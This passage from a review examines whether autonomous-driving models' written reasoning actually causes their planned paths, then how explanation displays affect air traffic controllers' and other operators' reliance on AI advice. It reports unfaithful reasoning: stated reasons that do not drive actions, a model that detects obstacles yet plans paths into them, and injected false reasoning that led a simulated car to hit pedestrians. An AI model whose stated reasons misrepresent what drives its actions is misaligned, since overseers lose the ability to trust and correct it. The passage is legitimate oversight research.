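If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the edit's effect is 0.6 metres. The researchers also blanked the cameras, which moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the same model's response to blank cameras.

| Edit | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
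|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0% | 7% | 26% | 7% |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 3% | 1% | 17% | 8% |
| Swap in a decision from another scene | 14% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Have a language model change the decision | 19% | 15% | 10% | −1% |
| Reverse the decision with a template | 18% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

The results for ORION come from 799 scenes in the DriveLM dataset, and the others come from 349 real driving events in NVIDIA's own dataset. AutoVLA showed much the same pattern on both datasets.

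Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three edits that changed the meaning of its text. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, changing the decision stated in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing the text.

Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's sentence also changed the car's path no more than paraphrasing it did. So in most of these scenes, the model could produce roughly the same path from the images and speed history alone. Its own sentence seems to have added little, although a false one could change the path.

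The comparison with blank cameras is limited because it measures how far the path moved, not whether the car did what the new sentence called for. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" might require a shift of only a metre or so, so a shift of 0.6 metres would follow the new sentence fairly well. Changing "stop" to "proceed" could require 30 metres, and 0.6 metres would be almost nothing. An average over both kinds of edit hides this difference.

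### Removing the object from the scene

In the second experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. Their image-editing program also erased shadows and reflections, which could otherwise reveal the missing object. They edited scenes for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA, and checked each edited scene for visible traces. The models then wrote new reasoning and produced new paths from the edited images.

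None of the models kept citing the missing object, which is good evidence that the reasoning depends on what the cameras see. But the path did not always match the new sentence. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 originally wrote "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". In the edited scene, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

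If the path stays the same without the truck, the truck probably did not determine it, however accurately the sentence described the scene. A passenger could not have known this, because the truck was there and nudging right was a sensible response to it.

### When the words match the action

A simpler check is to compare what a model writes with what it does. Manalu and colleagues took every scene in which a model wrote that it would move left or right and looked at which side its path ended on.

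| Model | Scenes that matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA (NVIDIA's dataset) | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% |

By this measure, AutoVLA looks far more faithful than Alpamayo-1.5, which does no better than chance. But the ranking was reversed in the editing experiment, because AutoVLA's path barely changed when the researchers changed the meaning of its reasoning.

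Agreement between a system's words and its action is not evidence that the words caused the action. AutoVLA, for example, receives a driving instruction as well as images. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "left" and steer left because of the instruction, without either output affecting the other.

Alpamayo may also be better than its low scores suggest. Its sentences often describe a nudge within the lane, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was heading. AutoVLA's statements probably concern larger manoeuvres, since the typical endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 metres apart, compared with 0.01 metres for Alpamayo-1.5. Bends could hide a nudge of half a metre, but the figures contain no evidence that the nudges took place.

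Nguyen and colleagues at Uber had found a similar reversal in June 2026 using a driving simulator. They checked whether each model's stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down was compatible with its next action. For ORION, the two were compatible in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance. For Alpamayo-1.5, the rate fell to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car, partly because the model had already slowed to a crawl while its stated intention was still to brake.

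The researchers then replaced ORION's reasoning text while the car drove on an empty road, and found that the text affected the car's path regardless of its meaning. When the text described a pedestrian blocking the lane, the car drove faster, averaging 8.17 metres per second instead of 6.45. One text that ORION had written itself did slow the car, shortening its planned path over three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.846 metres.

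Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of the sentences. A false sentence about a pedestrian shortened the path it planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and one about a stopped car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A sentence telling it to accelerate lengthened the path by 0.08 metres. Putting the model's own sentence back through the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure did not cause the braking.

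These shifts are small for a car that covers up to 17 metres in two seconds, but they accumulate. When the researchers inserted the sentence about a stopped car at every step and let the car drive, it travelled 20.1 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds. The speed history probably contributes, because each new plan starts from a car that has already slowed down.

A model whose written reasoning causes its actions can also act on false reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on a simulated road and inserted the false statement that the way was clear. The car stopped every time without the statement, but with it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The statement had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. They conclude that making reasoning faithful can let mistakes in the reasoning cause accidents.

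Alpamayo was trained on real camera footage, and the simulator's images differed from that footage. This probably reduced the images' influence and increased the text's, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

### Why one study found no effect

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., September 2026) reached a more negative conclusion. Most of the paper tests whether models understand cause and effect on the road, using 7,285 questions and 1,000 reference paths. Across 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with accuracy in predicting paths (r = −0.1). This shows that models that answer well do not necessarily drive well, but it does not show whether a model's sentence influences its own path.

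In a test described in the appendix, the researchers took one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and replaced the reasoning with five alternatives: slow down for a pedestrian, brake hard for a red light, accelerate, turn left and turn right. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not visibly change. They then masked the images, the speed history or both, and the five paths still did not spread apart. They concluded that the path generator never reads the reasoning.

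That seems to contradict the October study, which found effects of 14% to 19% in the same model. Several differences between the experiments could explain it:

- **Number of scenes.** Manalu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of driving events. If a tenth of the scenes shifted by 6.4 metres and the rest not at all, the average would be 0.64 metres, which is what they found for the most effective edit. A single scene would then show nothing nine times out of ten, and an open road with a green light is a likely place to find nothing.
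- **Measurement.** Chembu and colleagues compared the paths on a plot, by eye. The most effective edit in the October study moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on average. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, so a shift of that size along the road would be only 3% of the path's length. But a path that obeyed "turn left" would have been obvious, so the test does rule out strong obedience in that scene.
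- **No paraphrase.** Without one, the test could not have separated meaning from wording if the path had moved. This matters less for a result of no change.

The masking result is harder to explain, because the sentence had no effect even when the images and speed history were gone and it was the only specific information left. The new text may never have reached the path generator, for instance because the generator was still using internal values stored for the original sentence. Chembu and colleagues could have ruled this out with a positive control, an edit already known to move Alpamayo's path. The method worked on at least one other model, OpenREAD, which responded to the text once its images were masked. Another possibility is that Alpamayo's path generator falls back on one default path when it loses both of its usual inputs.

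The October result deserves more weight because it covers more scenes, measures the shift in metres and uses the kind of images the model was trained on. Chembu and colleagues limit their claim to the models and the scene they tested. Alpamayo-1.5's sentence most likely has a small influence on its path in ordinary driving, no visible influence in many scenes, and a larger influence when the images are unfamiliar or the obstacle is easy to miss.

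### Seeing a hazard without braking for it

A weak link between words and path matters more if the path also fails to respond properly to the images. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that this failure is common. They put a stationary obstacle in Alpamayo-1.5's lane in a simulator and compared each scene with the same scene without it. Of the paths the model planned, 58.1% would have taken the car into the space the obstacle occupied.

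The model had detected the obstacle. A simple classifier could distinguish the two versions of a scene almost perfectly from the model's internal image values, and the obstacle often appeared in the model's reasoning. The model also had enough time to stop. In 24 reconstructions of real scenes, the researchers placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead and let the model keep replanning as it approached. Frontal collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five, although gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to stop.

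To find out what the plan did depend on, the researchers removed one input at a time in 120 real driving clips. Removing the speed history changed the planned motion along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras, and swapping the reasoning changed it least. Images had much more relative influence on steering. For braking, then, blanking the cameras has a modest effect, and an effect 19% as large is small compared with the influence of the car's own speed.

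A related result from 273 recorded scenes is less convincing. The planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with its distance from a stationary object (0.01). Most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and none required the car to brake, so a good driver's plans might have shown much the same correlations.

The researchers also tried to change the reasoning without writing it themselves, by turning a car stopped 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of sentences that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, while the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the car changes the image as well as the text, so this test does not isolate the text's influence. With the car across the lane, though, a safety driver would see a call to stop almost every time, while the plan would be nearly the same as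 when such calls were rare.

The path generator can produce paths that stop. When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and steered the path from inside the model as it formed, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. The model had the evidence and could produce the right action, but the evidence had too little influence on the action.

A system's description of a scene can also be disconnected from its decision when the decision is in words. Cercola and colleagues tested Senna, a model that outputs a driving decision instead of a path. It chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases with a hazard and 12% of matched cases without one, even though it frequently described the stopped vehicle.

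A sentence like this can still help show what the model has detected. In one set of scenes, a detector that read Alpamayo's image values caught 71% of the hazards. Also flagging scenes where the reasoning expressed caution raised this to 87%, but increased false alarms from 11% to 18%. With a better detector, the reasoning caught almost no additional hazards and added many false alarms.

### Training a model to mean what it writes

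If the link is weak, developers can try to strengthen it in training. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, attempted this in July. They began with a strict definition based on causal mediation. Their model reasons in three stages, so a faithful decision would follow a single chain:

images → scene description → justification → decision → path

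Each stage may influence the path only through the stages after it. If an engineer overwrites the decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the images call for staying in the lane. In symbols,

p(path | do(decision = turn right), images) = p(path | turn right)

where "do" means that the engineer sets the decision by hand. The images are missing from the right-hand side because they should have no further influence once the decision is fixed. In the earlier pedestrian example, all 20 metres would have to go through the sentence.

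A car would drive badly if its path generator received only the decision "yield". The decision does not include the distance to the other vehicle, so the generator could not determine where to stop. Tang and colleagues make the related point that language describes geometry and motion only indirectly. Unless its reasoning includes measurements, a practical driving VLA needs to pass some information from the images directly to the path generator.

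Foutter and colleagues did not train on this definition, because checking it requires interventions on the model's reasoning, which they considered generally impractical to optimise. They used a weaker requirement, that five pairs of items be consistent with each other:

- the images and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
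- the justification and the path

They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to judge each pair. It learned from labels produced by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and reached a balanced accuracy of 87%, which means its accuracy averaged over consistent and inconsistent pairs. The driving model's reward then had two main parts, which can be written as

reward = −(path error) + Σ log P(pair is consistent)

where the sum covers the five pairs, P is Pinocchio's estimate, and path error is the average distance from the path a human driver took. The logarithm punishes clear contradictions heavily. A pair that Pinocchio rates 90% likely to be consistent costs the model 0.1, while one rated 10% costs 2.3.

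The researchers trained on about 100,000 scenarios from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany:

| Training | Path error | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Rewarded for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Rewarded for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Rewarded by Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Training with Pinocchio's reward produced the most consistent reasoning, but also a path error about 4% higher than training for accuracy alone did. Gemini also scored the final test, so some of the gain in consistency may come from learning what Gemini rates as consistent.

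The researchers also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path, with the two properly connected, in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but that is about five successes against three, which could easily be chance.

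None of these results shows that the reasoning came to control the path. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write perfectly consistent reasoning and still compute its actions without using it. ORION's words and actions, for example, usually agreed even though the meaning of the words had no influence. A direct test would apply Manalu and colleagues' edits to the model before and after training with Pinocchio, and check whether the path becomes more responsive to meaning.

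Alpamayo's developers also rewarded agreement between sentence and path, and Alpamayo-1.5 responds to a wider range of edits than Alpamayo-R1 does. This is some indirect evidence that such a reward can strengthen the link between the two. However, Alpamayo-1.5 also had a stronger underlying model and more training data, and its stated direction matched its path no more often than Alpamayo-R1's did.

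The agreement reward may also make models less accurate at answering questions. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of Chembu and colleagues' questions correctly, compared with 70.6% for a general-purpose model from the family it was built on. Chembu and colleagues suspect the reward is responsible, because it could penalise correct reasoning about unusual situations when that reasoning does not fit a typical path. They compared only three models trained in this way and did not retrain any with a different reward, so this remains a hypothesis.

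### Objections to these tests

Editing a model's reasoning puts it in a situation that training never covered. A model that has always read its own sentences may behave strangely when given text it didn't write, and its reaction may reveal little about how it normally drives. The paraphrase control partly addresses this problem, since the model didn't write the paraphrase either. Swapping in a decision from another scene also helps, because the model wrote that text itself. The mismatch between text and images is still unusual, but no control can remove it because the test depends on it.

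The direction of the change is better evidence than its size that a model used the meaning of the edited text. "Stop" shortened Alpamayo-1.5's path and "accelerate" lengthened it, which would not be expected if odd text merely confused the model. ORION's changes did not match the meaning of the text in this way, so they are not evidence that it understood the text. Tests with unfamiliar text could also miss a real influence, if a model has learned to disregard text that contradicts what the cameras show.

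Another objection is that the images and the sentence may each be enough to produce the action, so changing only one of them shows little. A car might keep braking after someone edits the sentence because the pedestrian is still visible, even though the original sentence alone would have made it brake.

When Chembu and colleagues tested this by masking the images, OpenREAD's path began to follow the text, which suggests that its reasoning is a backup that good images normally override. Alpamayo-1.5 showed no such change in that test, but in the simulator its action did follow the text when the pedestrian stood near the kerb. A small effect in ordinary scenes therefore does not prove that the text never matters. It does mean that in those scenes the car would have done much the same whatever the sentence was, so a passenger cannot assume that the sentence decided the action.

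Research on reasoning models outside driving also gives grounds for caution. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which biasing cues shifted language models' answers by up to 36% without appearing in the written reasoning. Foutter and colleagues cite later work that found unfaithful reasoning in everyday use, and found that many faithfulness tests identify causes poorly.

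That last finding applies to the driving tests too, and one failed test should not settle whether a model's reasoning affects its actions. A model might ignore its reasoning on an open road and depend on it at a complicated junction, or use it for steering but not for braking. Manalu and colleagues note that passing a single test is not conclusive either. These studies also used models that researchers can download and modify, so the results may not apply to the private systems in commercial robotaxis. Developers of those systems could run the same edits on their own models, with familiar images and in the situations where a wrong action would do the most harm. Until they do, a safety driver has no measured basis for relying on the car's stated reason, and should treat it as a report of what the car may have detected.

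## What should operators be shown, and does it help them judge?

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to an operator who has no time to read it or cannot tell from it whether the action is right. Researchers have tested this mainly with air traffic controllers and students supervising simulated vehicles. In the vehicle experiments, more explanation usually made the students more willing to accept good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice. Experienced controllers often preferred less explanation.

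### Seconds, minutes and afterwards

Most people read about four words a second. In the earlier braking example, the safety driver had 0.3 seconds to judge whether the car would stop for a pedestrian, enough time to read one word at best. An outline around the pedestrian on the windscreen would be quicker to take in, but it would show only that the car had detected someone, and Alpamayo-1.5 often planned paths into obstacles it had detected.

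Air traffic controllers usually have a few minutes to resolve a conflict, which is a pair of aircraft on course to pass too close, usually within 5 nautical miles of each other and less than 1,000 feet apart in height. Valle, Lema and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, worked with Spanish controllers to test a prototype that looked for conflicts up to ten minutes ahead. The controllers said they mainly needed to know which flights were involved, how much time was left, how close the aircraft would pass, the best solution, and when the diverted flight could return to its planned route. They wanted to see one solution by default and look up others if necessary.

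A second prototype was for planners who delay flights the day before so that no part of the airspace gets too full. It used a surrogate decision tree to give arguments for each delay and for the alternative. Even a day ahead, the planners said they would not consult details of how the program had reached its solution, though these could help in training and certification. In both trials, people cared more about what a solution would do than how the program had found it.

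Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, compared three displays with 21 people, about half of them experienced controllers and half students. The displays were:

- the proposed solution alone
- the solution with a heat map of the paths the program had found safe or unsafe
- a storyboard with a timeline, a less efficient alternative, and what to do if the controller delayed

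Participants rated how well they understood why the program had proposed its solution. On hard conflicts, the average rating was 3.44 out of 5 for all three displays, so the added explanations made no difference to it. All the experienced controllers preferred the plain solution, mainly because it let them decide sooner. They may have preferred it partly because it looked most like the tools they already used. But the test conditions also favored the explanations, because participants had at least 30 seconds to study each display and no other traffic to handle.

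Operators want explanations more after an event than during it. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed air traffic controllers to imagine using an AI adviser in 11 situations. All eight wanted an explanation when they had to write a report, and seven wanted one when they had to justify a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the system, or to find out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. They needed one less when the advice matched their own view, although the controller and the system can agree and both be wrong.

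These results favour giving operators one display for live work and another for training and review. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, propose this for Mallard, an experimental agent that tests each instruction in a simulator before issuing it. During live work, controllers would see the planned paths, any conflict alerts and the instructions ready to send. In training and review, they could replay each conflict and see which strategy the agent chose. The researchers have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet tested how well they work for controllers.

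Software could also adjust the level of detail automatically. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) proposes this for people who supervise autonomous ships from shore, with explanations that change according to workload, risk and the quality of the radio link. But the display would then change most in an emergency, when the operator has the least time to search for something that has moved.

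### What it is doing, why, and what comes next

Designers often decide what to put on a display using the situation-awareness-based transparency model, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2014. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The model has a level of information for each of these, as *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* sets out. Applied to MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, the levels might look like this:

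| Level | Question | Possible display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the system doing, and what for? | Pushing the nose down to prevent a stall |
| 2 | Why? | The left sensor reads above the threshold |
| 3 | What will happen next, and how certain is it? | Another push five seconds after you release the trim switch, unless you extend the flaps. The right sensor reads 20° lower, so there may be no stall |

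The crew would have benefited most from level 3. But the levels only describe what kind of information a display contains, so a display with all three can still show a false reason at level 2.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews 17 experiments, nine of which measured situation awareness. In those nine, showing operators more information either improved situation awareness or had no effect. But an operator can know what a system is doing and still make a bad decision about whether to let it continue, so some experiments also measure the decision.

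Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, did this with 131 students. In each of 200 missions, a student had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain along its route. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display gave roughly level 1 information, showing how much weight the program gave to each factor. In the other half, it covered all three levels, with graphs of how the program had calculated each vehicle's scores.

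| | Level 1 only | All three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the program (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

In 100 missions, the program gave correct advice 75 times and wrong advice 25 times. Students accepted about four more of the 75 correct recommendations with the fuller explanation than with the other display. They accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones with either display.

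The researchers also calculated two measures from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice people accepted, F is the share of wrong advice they accepted, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. With the fuller explanation, people distinguished correct advice from wrong advice better (d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15), but they also had a stronger tendency to agree (c fell from −0.25 to −0.39).

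The students therefore became better at telling good advice from bad, but they also became more willing to agree, so they still rejected only about 72% of wrong advice. Judging by the group averages, they would have rejected about 77% if their willingness to agree had stayed the same.

The program's advice helped little overall. The students chose the right vehicle in 83% of practice missions without advice, 82.5% of missions with advice and the shorter explanation, and 86.5% of missions with advice and the fuller explanation. The real benefit may be even smaller, because the missions without advice came first and people tend to improve at this kind of task with practice.

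About half the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they knew meant 60% or 90%. They used this information sensibly, but it did not reduce their total number of errors. When the program was highly confident, they accepted more of its correct advice (91% compared with 87%) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64% compared with 74%).

### The MAHALO experiment

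In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022) tested explanations with 34 professional air traffic controllers as part of the European project MAHALO. The researchers excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an agent that handled routine traffic and advised them on conflicts by proposing a new heading for one of the aircraft. The advice was of three kinds:

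- **Personal** advice imitated the controller's own habits.
- **Group** advice imitated the habits of the controllers in the study as a whole.
- **Optimised** advice ignored their habits and aimed to keep the aircraft apart with as small a detour as possible.

Each kind came with three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The highest also included text, which gave details such as the intended distance between the two aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two traffic scenarios.

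Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude. In Sweden, they could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft. The researchers recorded these responses, the time they took, and the final distance between the aircraft. They also asked the controllers about their workload, whether they agreed with and understood the advice, and whether it resembled their own solution.

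The level of explanation had no significant main effect on any of the seven measures. A main effect averages over all three kinds of advice, so it can hide effects in opposite directions. In one Italian scenario, a fuller explanation increased agreement with group advice but reduced agreement with personal and optimised advice. Where there was an overall trend, responses became less favourable as the explanation became fuller.

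The kind of advice affected how much controllers agreed with it, but not consistently. They agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario and least with it in one Swedish scenario. The target distance in the optimised advice was 6.6 to 7.7 nautical miles in Italy but about 10.6 in Sweden. The personal advice only loosely reflected how each controller worked, because most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time, and the researchers had only six examples of each conflict to base it on.

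A clearer pattern appeared when the researchers split the controllers into two halves, according to how close the distances they had left between aircraft in the first session were to the optimised advice. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, the typical controller in the closer half left the proposed distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. In one Swedish scenario, the typical change was 1.05 nautical miles in the closer half and 3.24 in the other.

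The other Italian scenario suggests why. With only the heading line, the half with more distant preferences agreed with the optimised advice more than the other half did. With the full explanation, they agreed less than the other half, although this difference was not statistically significant. A line does not clearly show how much space the aircraft will have, so some controllers probably did not notice that they disagreed until the text gave the number.

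Each half had only seven or nine people, and the researchers decided to divide them only after seeing the data. Seven measures, four scenarios and three levels of explanation allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would reach significance by chance. Eleven reached significance, ten of them in the expected direction and six with the fullest explanation. The pattern is probably real, but no single result is strong evidence.

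### Should a good explanation increase acceptance?

Westin and colleagues argue that an explanation should help the operator decide whether the advice suits the situation. It should increase acceptance of good advice and reduce acceptance of bad advice, so they consider it a mistake to treat higher acceptance as a sign that an explanation works, as many studies do.

Suppose a system gives 80 good recommendations and 20 bad ones. With one display, operators accept 72 of the good ones and 14 of the bad, or 86 in total. With another, they accept 76 of the good ones and 4 of the bad, or 80 in total. The second display leads operators to accept more good recommendations and fewer bad ones, but a study that measured only total acceptance would rank it lower.

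MAHALO could not make this comparison because its optimised advice was never clearly bad. The advice always aimed for a separation of at least 6.6 nautical miles, and the usual minimum is 5, so a controller who widened the gap was acting on a preference, not correcting an error. The study therefore shows that explanations can help people notice when they disagree with a system, but it did not test whether explanations help them notice when the system is wrong.

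In air traffic control, it is hard to tell a preference from a mistake, because a larger gap between aircraft can be a reasonable precaution against wind or a slow response from a pilot. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers set the distance they prefer and having the system optimise the rest. That would remove many disagreements about preference, and those that remained would be more likely to involve a mistake.

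### Watching two agents at work

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has built two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for efficient routes for many aircraft at once. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching both agents handle simulated traffic.

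For a chosen aircraft, both displays highlighted the other aircraft that the agent treated as relevant, and listed its recent instructions. Falcon's display also drew the complete planned route of each aircraft. Hawk has no such routes because it doesn't plan beyond its next instruction.

The highlighting let the controllers diagnose a fault. Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the difference was only 12 knots, which they considered "basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. Hawk was too cautious, and an engineer could look for the rule responsible.

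Hawk also baffled them by continuing to give headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would already have allowed to return to its own route. The display showed which aircraft Hawk was taking into account but not why it hadn't let this one return, which would have required a contrastive explanation.

Procter and colleagues note that controllers can look at Hawk's past instructions and judge whether they are consistent with a plan. But Hawk never made a plan, so any plan inferred this way would be plausible but unfaithful. Even experts can infer one. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe how instructors graded both agents by the standards for trainee controllers. In August 2025, after engineers had changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier, the instructors credited it with "forward planning". This fits Hawk's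 behaviour, but someone who took it literally would expect Hawk to know what it was going to do next.

Falcon's display showed more of what the agent had computed than Hawk's did, and the controllers found it harder to interpret. One said that Hawk immediately showed what was relevant, while Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, which was "a lot to interpret". This is probably partly because Falcon looks for the aircraft that affect a new arrival, then for others that affect those aircraft, and plans for all of them together. It can therefore turn one aircraft because of another that never comes near it.

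Falcon's routes were more optimised than Hawk's, but that did not make them better air traffic control. In the first round of grading, in January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only at handing aircraft over to the next sector as agreed, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. By August, Hawk had passed in everything except safety. Carvell and colleagues write that Falcon tends to favour highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. Controllers are taught orderly methods partly to keep aircraft safe if a pilot responds late or a radio fails, so a route that is hard to understand may also leave less room for error.

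The controllers in Procter and colleagues' preliminary study judged the agents by whether the agents worked to professional standards, and repeated mistakes made their judgements steadily more negative. But the controllers only watched and did not have to accept or reject anything. The study shows that a display can help experts find faults when they are looking for them, which is easier than finding them during a busy shift.

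### Why explanations can increase overreliance

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more experiments with the vehicle task and combines their results with those of four earlier ones. Across all six, fuller explanations led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster and trust the program more. The explanations also made people more inclined to agree with the program, and did not lead them to reject wrong advice more often.

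Other studies have found that fuller explanations can help or hinder people's judgment. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, fuller explanations led people to reject wrong advice less often. Gegoff and colleagues, in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, told people before each set of missions how reliable the program was. Fuller explanations helped them reject wrong advice when they knew the program was less reliable, but did not prevent overreliance when they believed it was highly reliable. This suggests that people check an explanation when they expect to find something wrong with it.

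The effort of checking therefore matters. In the vehicle task, the fuller explanation contained evidence of the program's errors. If the program had overlooked the rain, for example, the symbol for rain was on the map but missing from the graph. To notice this, a student had to compare several symbols and numbers in different parts of the screen. Students had up to 25 seconds but used about 11, and they were a second faster with the fuller explanation. They probably used the graphs to reach an answer sooner rather than to check the one they had.

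A better display would put the two numbers side by side, like the two sensor readings that the 737 MAX pilots needed, so operators could compare them at a glance. This only works if the second number comes from an independent source. If the rain had been missing from the map too, a clear explanation of the program's calculation would have looked correct.

Higher stakes can also make checking worthwhile, but the evidence is mixed. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, people checked more and rejected more wrong advice when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. The 2025 study used the same incentive and found no effect.

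Tatasciore and colleagues hoped that people would read an explanation more carefully if they had chosen to see it, so they let participants decide in each mission whether to open the fuller version. People opened it in 41% of missions, more often when they found the mission difficult, and 33 of the 161 participants never opened it. Their decisions were no more accurate than when they had no choice, which suggests that people can open an explanation without thinking about it.

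Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. In the first of the 2025 experiments, participants studied each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before the recommendation appeared, but fuller explanations still did not help them reject wrong advice. However, participants could rate a mission's difficulty without solving it. A stricter design would have operators make their own choice before seeing the system's, so that any disagreement is obvious. Rover planners have time for this, unlike safety drivers.

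Training can also make people think. In Narayan (2025), *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, participants learned how two simulated robots behaved by predicting their routes. Some also saw incorrect routes and had to correct them. The results suggest that working with these mistakes and explaining their reasoning helped people remember the robots' behaviour for longer. The tasks were small grid puzzles, and the study did not test whether people would later reject a robot's bad advice.

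Another option is to show the evidence for and against each choice without recommending one. Some of the students in Hurter and colleagues' study liked the heat map because it similarly let them work out their own solution, but they found that this took longer in complex conflicts. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on whether the operator or the system is more accurate. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, unaided students were right more often than the program, so removing its recommendation and keeping its calculations might have done little harm. If a system were right 99% of the time, people would probably make more mistakes without its recommendation than with it.

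An explanation can also reduce unwarranted trust by contradicting what the person assumed, as CW-Net's low value for "close to cyclist" did. This works only if the person notices the contradiction, which is easier with one surprising number than with three graphs.

### When an agent asks for permission

An AI agent is a program, often built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps. Developers can make it stop and ask a person before any risky step. The operator must then make the same kind of judgement as the students in the vehicle task, but the agent waits for an answer before acting.

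Suppose an agent that helps to run a chemical plant wants to close a cooling valve. A useful request would cover all three levels of the transparency model and also say how to reverse the action:

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Close valve 12 for 20 minutes |
| Purpose | To let a technician replace a flow meter |
| Expected result | The tank warms from 60°C to 68°C (limit 80°C) |
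| Uncertainty | Assumes that the second pump is running, which the agent has not checked |
| How to undo it | Reopen the valve, which takes 40 seconds |

The line about uncertainty is the most useful, because it gives the operator something specific to check. Ordinary software should generate the line about the exact action from the command itself, because a language model's description of the command may not match it. The approval should cover only that command, so the agent has to ask again if it changes the valve or the duration.

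In the 2024 vehicle study, students accepted about 72% of all recommendations with the shorter explanation and 75% with the fuller one. With the fuller explanation, they accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations and rejected 9% of the correct ones, even though their overall acceptance rate equaled the share of recommendations that were correct.

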